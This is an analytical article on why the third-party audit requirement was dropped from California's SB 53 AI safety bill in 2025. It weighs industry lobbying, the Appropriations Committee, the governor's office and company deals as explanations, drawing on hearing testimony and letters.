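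Opposition to the bill came before the audits. An early Senate committee analysis, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), lists no opponents, and Daylami confirmed in July that CalChamber had taken no position on the Senate's version. Opponents organised after the 8 July rewrite, and the July analysis lists six opposing groups. Dropping the audits was therefore unlikely to end their opposition by itself.

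The associations also got much of what they asked for. The table compares the main requests in their July letter with the September bill.

| Request in July | September bill |
|---|---|
| Limit the Attorney General's power to redefine who is covered | Granted: the power is gone |
| Stop counting contractors as employees | Granted: contractors lose their whistleblower protection |
| Count a "single incident" as a catastrophe, not a whole "course of conduct" | Granted |
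| Accept existing model cards instead of a new transparency report | Largely granted: the report can be part of a model card |
| Penalise false statements only if they are intentional, or at least reckless | Partly granted: reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt |
| Base the law on a model's risk, not its developer's size | Refused: the revenue threshold rose |
| Give companies 60 days to fix a violation | Refused |
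| Make the 15-day deadline for incident reports more flexible | Refused |

In their model card request, the associations wanted companies to publish only a high-level summary of their evaluations and of "the involvement of third-party assessments, if any". The signed law requires much the same. The weaker provision on third parties closely matches this written industry request, but it concerns the disclosure of evaluations, not compliance audits.

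The bill cut more on contractors than the letter had requested. The associations had suggested a new term, "covered person", that could include both employees and contractors. Either someone asked for more in private or legislators cut more than they had to. Still, the associations won on so many other points that CalChamber's objection to the audits probably played some part in their removal.

### What the Appropriations Committee said

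On 29 August, Buffy Wicks, the chair of the Appropriations Committee, announced that SB 53 had passed the committee "as amended to strike the third party audit requirement" and to raise the revenue threshold, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2025). She gave no reason before moving to the next bill.

Wicks described the changes to four of Wiener's other bills that day as "author's amendments", but did not use the phrase for SB 53. This may be a small clue that the committee, rather than Wiener, initiated the cut. However, she also left the phrase out for two of his other bills, and an author may well have agreed to a change without that label.

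The audits were probably not removed to save the state money, though Wicks had opened the hearing by stressing its budget problems. Companies would have paid the auditors, and the state's main task would have been to handle a few summaries a year from 2030.

The California Legislature's floor analysis repeats the Appropriations Committee's cost estimates. The Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff positions and outside consultants. The estimate covers incident reports, investigations, publications and enforcement, and does not mention audits. The committee was not against audits in general, since on the same morning it passed another Wiener bill, on the companies that manage prescription drug benefits, with amendments that added financial audits.

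### The governor's part

Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047. In July Wiener told the Privacy Committee that, because of the veto, he needed to make sure the administration would be "on board". He said talks had begun and would accelerate. Jacqui Irwin, an Assembly member who had not voted for SB 1047, urged him to spend the next two months working with the opposition and to look at what the governor had said. So when Wiener accepted the audit requirement, he already had a strong reason to give up anything that might lead Newsom to veto the new bill.

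Testimony at the September hearing confirms that the governor's office took part in negotiations over the bill. Wiener said he had worked "intensively with stakeholders including the administration" since July, according to CalMatters. Adam Billen, vice president of public policy at Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said that the "most recent final round of amendments" came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. But that round was the rewrite of 5 September, and the audit requirement had been removed a week earlier. Billen's testimony therefore does not show that Newsom's office asked for the removal of the audits.

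Wiener described the recent changes at that hearing without mentioning the audits. He may have meant to cover only the latest round, but he did mention the $500 million threshold, which Wicks had announced in the same sentence as the removal of the audit requirement. No one else brought up the audits either, even though this was the committee that had added the requirement.

It is also unclear whether Newsom disliked audits. SB 1047 would have required them, but he did not object to them in the passages of his veto message that committee staff reprinted. He complained that the bill covered only the largest models and applied strict standards even to basic uses.

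The governor's office and industry pressure partly overlap as explanations. Transformer described the 2024 veto as Newsom giving in to industry pressure. It also quoted Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, which supported SB 53, on the governor's need for money from the tech industry. Both are critics' judgements. But if the governor's staff wanted the audits removed because companies had complained to them, the claim about industry pressure would be right even if no company had asked Wiener to remove them.

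### What individual companies sought

On 11 August, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom directly to treat developers as compliant with California's requirements if they signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice for AI, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The request, as Transformer reported it, did not mention audits. Granting it might still have exempted OpenAI from them, since a company that the state already treated as compliant would presumably not need an auditor to check.

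The September bill contains a much narrower version of this idea. It lets the Office of Emergency Services accept federal rules in place of the state's only if they are at least as strict. Staff discussed the provision under incident reporting. OpenAI may have influenced it, but the resemblance is not evidence about the audit clause.

Transformer was told that opponents were making their case mostly in Wiener's office rather than in public. They complained of needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. Transformer did not report the complaints about paperwork or trade secrets as arguments against audits, although an annual audit could easily count as paperwork and a company could worry that an auditor with access to internal records would expose its secrets.

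The companies were also spending money on politics. Transformer cited a Politico report that OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic ties over the previous year. Meta had launched Meta California, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections). Another super PAC, Leading the Future, had backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. All of this happened before 29 August, so legislators would have known that the industry was ready to spend heavily against AI regulation, whether or not anyone mentioned audits to them.

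State lobbying filings could fill only part of this gap. California requires organisations that employ lobbyists to report each quarter what they spent and which bills they tried to influence. A filing that named SB 53 would show that a company had lobbied on the bill while the audit clause was in it, but not what the company had asked for or which side it was on. Anthropic, which supported the bill in September, could have filed a report much like an opponent's. Better evidence would be a letter or email from late July or August asking for the clause to be removed, or an account from someone who was in the negotiations.

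### Whether the removal bought support

Wiener or the Appropriations Committee may instead have traded the audits for support. The audits would have been fairly easy to give up, because they had come from the Privacy Committee rather than the sponsors and would not have started for more than four years.

Anthropic is the obvious candidate for such a deal because it was not among the bill's supporters in July but was by September. In its letter to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. That would have been harder to say of a bill that required annual audits. But the letter doesn't mention audits, and the bill had changed in a dozen other ways since July. Anthropic also called for mandatory auditing the following year, which makes it a less likely source of the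 demand, though it may have changed its mind.

The trade associations continued to oppose the bill. The number of groups registered against it rose from six in July to nine in September, as the Business Software Association, the Consumer Technology Association and the Los Angeles County Business Federation joined. CalChamber, TechNet, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress all appeared on 11 September to confirm that they were still opposed. If removing the audits was meant to win these groups over, it failed. But they may still have asked for it, since a group can get some of what it wants and still oppose a bill.

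Their opposition had become milder. In July Daylami had gone through her objections to the bill one by one. In September she only thanked Wiener for his work and referred the committee to her letter. Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked why the large platforms weren't taking a position. Wiener replied that he couldn't speak for them, but they weren't there. If he got anything in return for dropping the audits, it was probably this milder opposition.
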